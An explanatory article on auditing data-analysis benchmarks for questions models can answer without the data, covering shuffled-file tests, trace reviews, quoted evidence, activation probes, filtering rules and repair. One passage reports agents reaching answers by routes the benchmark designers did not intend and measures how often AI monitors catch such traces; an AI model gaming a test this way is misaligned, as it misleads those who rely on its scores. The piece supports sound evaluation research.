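For five datasets, the average answer with the real data was above 50 and the overlap was below the preset limit of 0.2, so the agent's "yes" clearly depended on the data. For a dataset about schools, the average was 55.8 but the overlap was 0.28, so the support for a "yes" was weaker. For the other five, the average answer was below 50 and the overlap was as high as 0.84.

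A high overlap does not always mean that the agent ignored the file. If the real data contain no effect, a careful analyst will answer "no" with both the real and the shuffled data. A "yes" with shuffled data does not have to come from memory either. When Rewolinski and colleagues inspected such answers, they found that the agent had used the data but analysed them badly, either by misunderstanding statistical significance or by trying several tests and relying on the one with the lowest p-value.

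They also shuffled the column names but left the values in place. In a separate analysis with another agent system, this tended to change the conclusions more than their other variations did. The agent may have relied on what the names suggested, but a wrong column name also makes correct code read the wrong values. Replacing the names with neutral labels avoids this problem, provided the agent also gets a key explaining the labels.

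A tester can also supply a damaged file or add an irrelevant one. *BioAgent Bench* (2026), a test of agents on biological data, did both and searched the traces for code that used the irrelevant file. In one task, the information about the samples was scrambled, and the agent carried on and produced incorrect results. The agent showed poor judgement, but the errors also suggest that its answer came from the file. In another task, the agent noticed the damage and stopped, as a careful analyst would.

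### Following the answer through the trace

A tester can check an agent's trace to see whether it worked with the data. The agent should have opened the right file and run code on it without an error, and its final answer should match the output. The code should also do what the question asks, which is harder to check.

*Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) uses the term "Correct Answer / Invalid Trace" for cases where the answer is right but the recorded computation does not support it, for example because the code used the wrong filter or time period. The changed-file test can miss such errors. In the example with six patients, an agent that compared medians instead of averages would answer correctly with both files because the two measures happen to agree, but the mistake would be visible in the trace.

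Traces can also show that an agent relied on memory even when it had everything it needed. In a security task that Mohl and colleagues examined, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a program's secret key was known to be "Dtale" and used it without looking it up. The human reviewer and the AI models checking the traces were unsure whether this broke the rules, because the key was public knowledge.

Reading traces takes a long time, so Mohl and colleagues tested whether AI models could do some of the work. One task was to detect agents that had found the answer in a way the benchmark's designers had not intended. GPT-5.4 caught an estimated 70% of these cases and wrongly flagged 16% of the other traces. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 42% and wrongly flagged 5%. Their true performance may be worse, because the human reviewers could see the models' verdicts when making their own.

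Missed cases affect how many traces a tester needs. Suppose 5% of traces contain a violation and a reviewer catches a share s of them. The chance of finding none in n traces is

(1 − 0.05 × s)ⁿ

A human reviewer who catches 80% of cases has about a 5% chance of finding none in 75 traces. A model that catches half would have to review about 120 traces for the chance to be that low. Finding none in a dozen traces is therefore very weak evidence that there are none to find.

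Even a trace with correct code doesn't prove that the answer came from the file, because an agent may already know the answer and run the analysis as a formality. The tester can save the agent's code and run it on a changed version of the file. If the output stays the same, the code may contain typed-in values or use the wrong part of the table. If the output changes correctly, the code depends on the data, but the agent might still have given its remembered answer if the code's output had contradicted it. Testing for that requires running the agent again from the start with the changed file.

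### Requiring evidence for each answer

For documents, a tester can ask the model to quote the passage that supports its answer. Nandula did this with 1,000 questions about company filings. Each answer had to include a page number and an exact quotation containing the figure, and a program looked up the quotation in the filing. Ten small models, with reasoning off or at a low setting, each answered between 17% and 83% of the answerable questions correctly and with valid evidence.

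Between 16 and 167 wrong answers per 1,000 questions also passed the checks, depending on the model and setup. In the setup without retries or extra reasoning, 57% of these had the wrong scale or unit, and 30% came from the wrong column or period of the correct line. For example, Qwen3.5-9B quoted the right line from a Bank of America filing but took −2,874 from it instead of 3,145. Such mistakes suggest that the model had read the filing, because a remembered answer would be unlikely to match a neighbouring column.

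Letting models retry after a failed check raised accuracy by up to 3.9 points, but it never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed. Of the 177 answers that Phi-4 retried, 16 became wrong answers with acceptable evidence. Nandula points out that a model can keep a wrong number and find a line that contains it. A model could also find a line that contains an answer it remembered, so a valid quotation shows that the file contains the answer but not that the model got it from there.

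Another person must also be able to check the evidence. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, distinguishes a model's unverified citation from a "receipt", which a third party can verify against a fixed copy of the file. No sentence in the file can be quoted to support a correlation over 15,000 rows. Its receipt would have to be the code, the version of the file and the output, so that someone else could repeat the calculation.

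### Looking for ungrounded answers inside the model

*Mirage Probes* tries to detect when a model has an image but gives an answer that does not depend on it. It uses probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes input. If a probe worked reliably, a tester could flag suspect answers in the normal run.

To train the probes, the researchers labelled an answer as ungrounded if the model gave the same answer, in similar words, without the image. They labelled it as grounded if the model expressed uncertainty or said it could not answer without the image. They left out cases where the model gave a different confident answer. To stop the probes from learning the topic of each question instead, they reworded questions until the same image produced one grounded and one ungrounded answer.

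| Method, on three benchmarks combined | Ovis2.5-2B | Qwen3-VL 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that sees only the words of the response | 65% | 52% |
| Probe on activations with the image | 72% | 61% |
| Probe on the difference between activations with and without the image | 92% | 77% |

The probe that uses only the run with the image beats the text classifier by 7 to 9 points, so the activations seem to contain some information that the wording does not. But the probe's accuracy is 61% to 72%, compared with about 50% for random choice, so it would mislabel too many answers to be useful for checking individual answers.

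The probe that compares the two runs is much more accurate, but it needs a run without the image. Its accuracy may also be partly circular, because the labels depend on how similar the two responses are, and similar responses are likely to produce similar activations.

More fundamentally, the labels do not establish whether the model used the image. A model that answers "pneumonia" both with and without an X-ray may still have examined the X-ray when it had it. The researchers acknowledge that their labels are only a proxy and their evidence is only correlational. Changing the images would help test the probe's results, because an answer that changes to match the altered image must depend on it.

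*Mirage Probes* also proposes that a model giving an ungrounded answer may either rely on the wording of the question or form an internal representation of an image that does not exist. To separate these causes, the researchers measured how much the question raised the log probability of the correct answer, compared with the prompt "What is the answer?" alone. For Ovis2.5-2B, the average change was +1.20 on MMMU-Pro but −0.41 on the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD. Since the radiology questions did not make the correct answers more likely on average, the researchers suspect that imagined images play a larger role there. They present this as a hypothesis, which they could test by altering the model's activations and checking whether its answers change.

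Probes also require access to a model's activations, which companies rarely provide for commercial models. For an agent that analyses tables, the trace is easier to obtain and more direct, because the tester's own program records all the code the agent runs.

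## Removing or repairing questions that do not need the file

Nie and colleagues used their audit to filter QRData and DAEval. After the manual check for faulty questions, they dropped every question that at least three of the five models had answered correctly without its file. This rule depends only on whether the answers were right, so it does not distinguish between memorisation, prior knowledge and surface patterns.

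The manual check and the rule together appear to have removed 39% of QRData's questions, leaving 251 of 411, and 30% of DAEval's, leaving 181 of 257. The totals of 251 and 181 are inferred from other figures. GPT-5.1's score of 60.16% on the filtered QRData, for example, corresponds to 151 correct answers out of 251. The two totals also add up to 432, which is DSGym's 972 analysis questions minus 90 new biology tasks and the 450 tasks listed for DABstep on Harbor, an online registry of benchmarks.

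Many of the 76 questions removed from DAEval cannot have been shortcuts. If accuracy with the files was about 90%, the relative drop of 86.8% implies a no-file accuracy of about 12%, or 0.6 correct answers per question across the five models. Each question the rule removes has at least three correct answers, so the rule can remove at most a fifth of the questions it is applied to. It therefore removed at most about 45 of the 76, and the manual check must have removed at least about 31. QRData's no-file accuracy was too high for this reasoning to give a useful limit.

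Nie and colleagues write in their post for Together AI that the removed questions were probably in the models' training data, but the filter would also remove questions like the one about the "smoke" variable.

### How often guessing triggers the rule

If five models guess independently and each has a chance p of being right, the chance that at least three are right is

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

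The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five correct answers. With four options, p is 1/4 and the terms are 90/1,024, 15/1,024 and 1/1,024, which add up to about 10%. The table also shows the effect of stricter rules.

| Options | At least three of five right | At least four right | All five right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | 19% | 3% |
| Three | 21% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Four | 10% | 2% | 0.1% |

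Random guessing scores an average of 38.1% on QRData's multiple-choice questions, which would fit a mix of two- and three-option questions. With that mix, the three-of-five rule would remove about 29% of them, or about 70 of the 248, even if the models guessed every answer. The actual number removed because of lucky guesses is probably lower, because the models did know some of the answers and the rule would have removed those questions anyway.

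Models learn from similar text, though, so they often guess the same option. If all five always chose the same option, they would all be right or wrong together, and requiring all five to be right would no longer help. The rule would remove half of the two-option questions, a third of the three-option questions and a quarter of the four-option questions.

When models share a guess, the rule also skews the remaining questions. Suppose 100 questions ask which of two groups in a medical trial did better, the answer is "treatment" for 60 of them, and every model says "treatment" when it has no file. The rule removes those 60 questions. The answer to all 40 remaining questions is "control", so a model that learned this pattern could score 100% without the files.

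Repeated runs help only when a model's guesses vary. If a model must be right in at least two of three runs to count as correct, random guessing leads to the removal of about 3% of four-option questions instead of 10%, and 11% of three-option questions instead of 21%. The rate for two-option questions stays at 50%. Requiring a model to be right in all three runs cuts the two-option rate to under 2%, but misses more real shortcuts. If each model can use a shortcut 80% of the time, the original rule detects it in 94% of cases and the stricter rule in 52%.

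*VIRA-Bench* (2026), which asks about videos of online tutoring, drops a question if both of its validators answer it correctly without the video. This removed 240 of 2,260 questions, or 10.6%. If the questions have four options, two independent guesses would both be right about 6% of the time, so luck could account for more than half of the removals.

*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests judgement in long tasks by asking which of two candidates is better. Its first filter removes a question only if all four judges choose correctly without the record of the task. Four independent guesses would all be correct about 6% of the time, yet the filter cut 1,809 questions to 729. Most of the 1,080 removed questions must have contained some clue that all four judges picked up on. A second filter keeps a question only if all four judges answer correctly with the full record. This guards against wrong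 answer keys, but it also removes any question too hard for the judges.

Checking a threshold against questions that people have examined is a better way to choose it. For *ComparisonQA* (2024), a set of factual questions, experts marked the shortcuts in a random sample of 200. The researchers then varied how many models had to answer wrongly and how uncertain the models had to be, and counted how many marked shortcuts survived. With the settings they chose, 2.1% of the questions contained shortcuts. Uncertainty worked better than correctness at finding sound questions without shrinking the dataset too much. An audit of tables could use the same approach, but would have to measure uncertainty from repeated runs if the models do not provide probabilities.

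### Why scores fall after filtering

Every model in DSGym's comparison scored lower on QRData after the shortcut filter, by up to about 21% of its earlier score. Nie and colleagues take this as evidence that shortcuts had raised the scores. That is probably right, but the filter can lower scores even if no question has a shortcut.

A benchmark might have 100 two-option questions that nobody can answer without the file. With the file, a model can solve 60 of them and guesses on the other 40, so it scores about 80%. Without the file, it guesses on all 100 and gets about 50 right. If a tester removes those 50, about 30 of the remaining questions will be ones the model can solve with the file, and about 20 will be ones it cannot. The model's scores on the remaining questions depend on whether it repeats its earlier guesses.

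| | Before filtering | After filtering, same guesses | After filtering, new guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| With-file accuracy | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| No-file accuracy | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Absolute drop | 30 points | 60 points | 30 points |

If the model makes the same guesses when retested, the filter has removed the questions the model happened to guess correctly and left the ones it guessed wrong. The benchmark then appears to depend much more on its files, even though the remaining questions are no better than before.

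Filtering also tends to remove easy questions, which lowers scores even when models have the file. This could explain why small open-weight models had the largest relative falls on QRData. Suppose the filter removes a third of the questions. A strong model that scores 70% overall and 80% on the removed questions falls to 65%, a relative fall of 7%. A weak model that scores 50% overall and 70% on the removed questions falls to 40%, a relative fall of 20%. The weak model loses more because more of its score came from easy questions, whether or not it used the files to answer them.

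The same doubt applies to a 4-billion-parameter model that Nie and colleagues trained on 2,000 examples made with DSGym. Its score fell less than those of other small models, which they interpret as less reliance on shortcuts. But training had raised its score on the filtered QRData from 45.3% to 59.4%, and a higher score makes the relative fall smaller. The training questions also came from tables in QRData and DABstep, so the model may have become familiar with the data.

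#### Comparing pruning with random removal

A tester can compare the filtered benchmark with random subsets of the same size. If random removal changes the gap between the two accuracies just as much, choosing which questions to remove had no measurable benefit. In the example above, random removal would leave the drop at 30 points, so this comparison would not reveal the effect of repeated guesses. The tester therefore also needs to measure the result with new runs, preferably on models that were not used in the filtering.

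Brown and colleagues used random removal to test Iterative Bias Pruning, a method for cleaning benchmarks of images and videos. It builds on the Test-set Stress-Test and works in a loop:

1. Train a program without images on some of the questions, and score how well it answers the others.
2. Remove the batch of questions with the highest scores.
3. Train and score again on the questions that remain.
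4. Stop after removing a set number of questions, or when no remaining score is above a chosen limit.

The loop comes from AFLite, an earlier filtering method used to build WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. Rescoring after each batch is necessary because every removal changes the pattern of answers. If 2 is the answer to most counting questions and the first batch removes too many questions with that answer, 3 may become the best guess.

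Brown and colleagues also made a version of VSI-Bench called VSI-Bench-Debiased, using filters written by hand for each type of question instead of the loop. One filter removed questions about objects whose size was close to the average for their kind. They tested each method on the video model they had trained on questions from VSI-Bench's templates. The gap in the table is the model's score with the video minus its score without the video.

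| Method | Questions removed | Gap after pruning | Gap after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 0% | 12.4 points | |
| Filters written by hand | 54.0% | 16.7 points | 12.4 points |
| Loop within each question type | 54.0% | 14.1–14.7 points | 12.2–12.4 points |
| Loop within each answer format | 19.5% | 12.4 points | 12.2 points |

The hand-written filters lowered the model's score without the video from 44.7 to 32.0, and its score with the video from 57.1 to 48.7. Results varied by only about 0.6 points across random removals of the same number of questions, so chance does not explain the wider gap between the two scores. The improvement is still modest, because the model's score without the video is 66% of its score with the video, compared with 78% before.

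The gap also widened for Cambrian-S, a model built for spatial reasoning, from 19.2 to 26.0 points. For five other models, the change ranged from −0.5 to +2.2 points. This makes sense if the two models with large changes had learned the benchmark's patterns and the others mostly had not. A designer who tested only an ordinary model might therefore wrongly conclude that the pruning had failed.

As a check, Brown and colleagues applied the loop to MMMU, where their stress test had found few learnable patterns. Using it to remove 100 questions widened the gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points. Removing 100 questions at random, repeated a thousand times, gave gaps from 4.6 to 8.8 points, so the pruning did no better than chance. This check is weak, however, because the model they used had also shown almost no change on VSI-Bench-Debiased.

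### What removal costs

A smaller benchmark gives less precise scores. For a model that scores 60%, cutting QRData from 411 to 251 questions widens the 95% confidence interval from about ±4.7 to ±6.1 points. On the filtered version, GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 all scored between 60.2% and 61.8%, a difference of about four questions, which is too few to rank them.

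Removal also changes what the benchmark covers. The filters for VSI-Bench-Debiased removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. A model's score could therefore change because the mix of questions changed. For this reason, Brown and colleagues release the filtered set as a separate benchmark. In a benchmark like QRData, a filter would tend to remove multiple-choice questions and leave the numerical ones, so testers should compare scores within each format.

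Different filters remove different questions. On VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues compared removals based on a language model with removals based on a random forest. The two methods together removed 1,132 distinct questions, but only 68 were removed by both. Part of this difference may arise because the methods removed different numbers of questions and ranked them by different scores. Rankings from two different language models overlapped more, with about 60% of their top thousand questions in common.

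A filter also puts the models used to run it at a disadvantage. It removes the questions that those models can answer by guessing or from memory, but not the ones that only other models can answer that way. For this reason, Asadi and colleagues restrict comparisons after B-Clean to the models used in the cleaning. Nie and colleagues do not name the five models in their filter, so readers can't tell which DSGym scores this affects.

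Filters also go out of date. MMMU-Pro, an early example of this filtering for images, removed the questions in MMMU that text-only models answered correctly. In tests by Asadi and colleagues, newer models still answered 45% to 50% of the remaining questions correctly without the images. Asadi and colleagues describe these as four-option questions, so the guessing formula implies that the models could answer roughly 26% to 33% without guessing. Some of the newer models may have seen the benchmark during training, and all of them can probably answer more from general knowledge than the models used in the original filter. Designers therefore have to repeat the test when stronger models appear and give each filtered version its own version number.

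### Repairing questions instead

Repairing a question keeps its topic and file, so it can avoid some of these drawbacks. The right repair depends on why the question can be answered without the file. The table shows possible repairs for three questions discussed earlier.

| Question | Why a model can answer it | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Is the smoke variable numerical or categorical? | The column name suggests the answer | Ask what percentage of the people over 50 smoke, to one decimal place |
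| Which acupuncture trial group had more pain-free patients? | A textbook reports the counts | Draw a new sample of patients from the table, and ask for the difference in percentage points |
| How does living in upland areas relate to the faster evolution of body size in fish? | The question states the finding | Ask how the rates differ between habitats, and by what factor |

Rewriting the wrong options is the smallest change. *SLU-2K* (2026), a benchmark for sign-language translation, does this automatically. Of 2,294 questions generated from one dataset, 1,471 passed a first test for weakness and 823 failed. Rewriting the wrong options saved 424 of the failed questions, about half. On a second dataset, the same process saved 298 of 752, or 40%. Later checks removed some of the repaired questions, but repair still recovered many that filtering alone would have discarded.

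New answer options need the same test without the file as the old ones, because a rewrite can replace one giveaway with another. New options also cannot help when there are only a few sensible choices, such as "treatment" and "control".

Asking for a computed value almost eliminates lucky guesses, but many questions have to be dropped in the conversion. *Think you have Solved Direct-Answer Question Answering?* (2021) converted multiple-choice science questions to ones requiring a written answer. Crowdworkers removed about 60% of the originals, and in-house reviewers removed another 10%, including questions that were too open, such as "Name an insect." Fewer questions about tables may be lost, since a well-specified calculation has one answer. QRData's questions about which of two medical findings causes the other are harder to convert because the answer is not a number.

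A question that asks for a computed value also has to depend on data the model cannot recall. Asking for the difference between the original acupuncture groups would not be enough, because a model that can recall the counts could calculate it. Drawing new rows for the file makes the recalled counts wrong, and LastingBench rewrote passages for a similar purpose. The designer then has to recalculate the answer key and check that the new answer differs from the old one by more than the scoring tolerance.

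#### Private and recent files

Keeping a file private protects against models recalling its data from training. Asadi and colleagues recommend private or regularly updated benchmarks because public ones eventually end up in training data. But outsiders cannot check a private answer key, and testing a commercial model means sending the questions to the company that runs it. A model may also answer correctly from general knowledge, for example by guessing that a shop's sales rise in December without seeing its private records.

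The new biology tasks in DSGym show why newly written questions need a no-file run too. Nie and colleagues describe the shortcut filter only for the older benchmarks. Experts built the 90 new tasks, called DSBio, from data in published studies, reproducing some reported findings and devising new analyses. A second expert had to solve each task independently. One published example asks which cell type correlates best with the largest cluster in data from the aorta. The answer is "Smooth Muscle", which someone might well guess from knowing that the wall of the aorta is largely smooth muscle. Another example offers 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% as options, so a random choice is right a quarter of the time.

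#### Generated data

A program can create files that no model has seen. *InfiniteScienceGym* (Bentham and Srikumar, 2026) presents a generator that builds a complete folder of research data from one number, called a seed. The same seed always gives the same folder, so a tester can publish a list of seeds instead of the files, or keep the seeds secret until the test.

The generator first picks one of 780 scientific specialities. A small language model, Qwen3 4B, then invents a project with hypotheses and variables, and designs the folders and file names. For each independent variable, it chooses a statistical distribution, such as a normal distribution with a given mean. For each dependent variable, it writes a short Python function that calculates the value from other variables, sometimes with random noise. The generator uses these rules to fill the tables. A separate program has access to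 the rules and data, so it can write questions and compute exact answers. Answering a typical question requires finding the median remaining glucose in files with certain dates and acidity levels, counting only rows within a given range.

GPT-5.4 scored 49.2% on 500 such questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43.7%. Some questions have no answer because the necessary data are missing, and the model should recognise this. Nineteen experts, covering 6 of the 22 scientific fields, judged the folders plausible.

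A model cannot recall the values in generated data, but it may still answer some questions correctly without the file. Questions about whether a hypothesis holds have three possible answers (yes, no and not possible), so a random guess is right a third of the time. A language model also wrote the relationships between the variables, and it probably favoured ones that seem sensible. Another language model could then guess that acidity affects the growth of yeast because both learned this from similar text. Bentham and Srikumar suggest building folders that contradict plausible beliefs, which would make such guesses fail. They also warn that models might exploit regularities in the generator, and they present generated data as a complement to real data, with more control but less realism.

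Rewording must also make generated questions sound natural without changing their meaning. When other language models reworded the questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 41.9% on the best versions and 27.8% on the worst. Careless repair can therefore lower scores for reasons unrelated to the file.

### Whether prior knowledge should count against a benchmark

Nie and colleagues count prior knowledge as a shortcut, mainly because the benchmarks are meant to measure data analysis, and an answer that a model can give without the data is not evidence of analysis. Prior knowledge is also least reliable in the cases where the data matter most. For example, an analyst who assumes that a treatment works because most published treatments do will miss the trial in which it did not. Bentham and Srikumar raise the related concern that a model may dismiss a surprising result because it conflicts with what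 is already known, and that benchmarks drawn from published research contain few cases that would reveal this.

Human analysts, however, use prior knowledge all the time to choose a method, interpret column names and notice impossible values. Dang and colleagues similarly defended above-chance scores on VMMU without pictures as ordinary exam technique. If a designer removes every question with an expected answer, the remaining questions cover only unusual findings, which are a poor sample of analysts' work.

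In DSGym, Nie and colleagues attributed 85% to 96% of failed attempts on DSBio, depending on the model, to poor understanding of the field. One task required comparing cells from blood and lung, but no cells were labeled "blood". The agent substituted lymph node cells, while the experts had used spleen cells. Both needed the file to calculate an answer, but getting the right answer depended on knowledge of biology.

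A DAEval question has the opposite problem. The task is to find which variable correlates most strongly with countries' happiness scores, and the answer key lists "Happiness Rank". Claude Sonnet 4 left out the rank because it comes directly from the score, and named economic output instead. That answer was wrong because the instructions were to compare all other numerical variables. But many analysts would have made the same choice, since a correlation between a score and its own ranking is of no interest.

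The disagreement is mostly about what the score is meant to measure. For a company that wants to know how often an assistant gives correct answers about familiar data, answers from prior knowledge are as useful as any others. But questions that the assistant can answer without the file do not belong in a score used as evidence that it can analyse new data. The benchmarks in the DSGym audit are presented as tests of that ability, so it is reasonable to exclude such questions from their main scores. The questions can be kept and scored separately to show what the model already knows.

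The best questions for testing analysis require both knowledge and the file, like the one about blood and lung cells. That question would stay in the benchmark after a no-file run, because knowing about the spleen is not enough to work out the answer to four decimal places. Brown and colleagues let the designer decide whether to rewrite a flagged question, vary the answers or accept the bias. Designers who accept the bias should say so when they report scores.

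### What a benchmark report should publish

A report on a filtered or repaired benchmark should include enough detail for readers to judge the filter and repeat it:

1. With-file accuracy, no-file accuracy and the guessing floor for each model and answer format, with error intervals.
2. The exact filtering rule, the names and versions of the models that ran it, the dates, and the number of runs per question.
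3. The number of questions removed for faulty keys and the number removed as shortcuts, as separate figures.
4. The number of questions that the rule would remove if every model guessed. For 100 two-option and 100 four-option questions under the three-of-five rule, this is about 60 if the guesses are independent and 75 if all the models guess alike.
5. Scores on the full benchmark, the filtered version and random subsets of the same size, including scores from models that took no part in the filtering.
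6. The mix of topics, answer formats and correct options before and after filtering.
7. A list of the removed and repaired questions with the reason for each, so that others can restore them or test them again. If the key is secret, the list can use question numbers.
8. A version number and a date or event that will trigger the next test, such as the release of a clearly stronger model.
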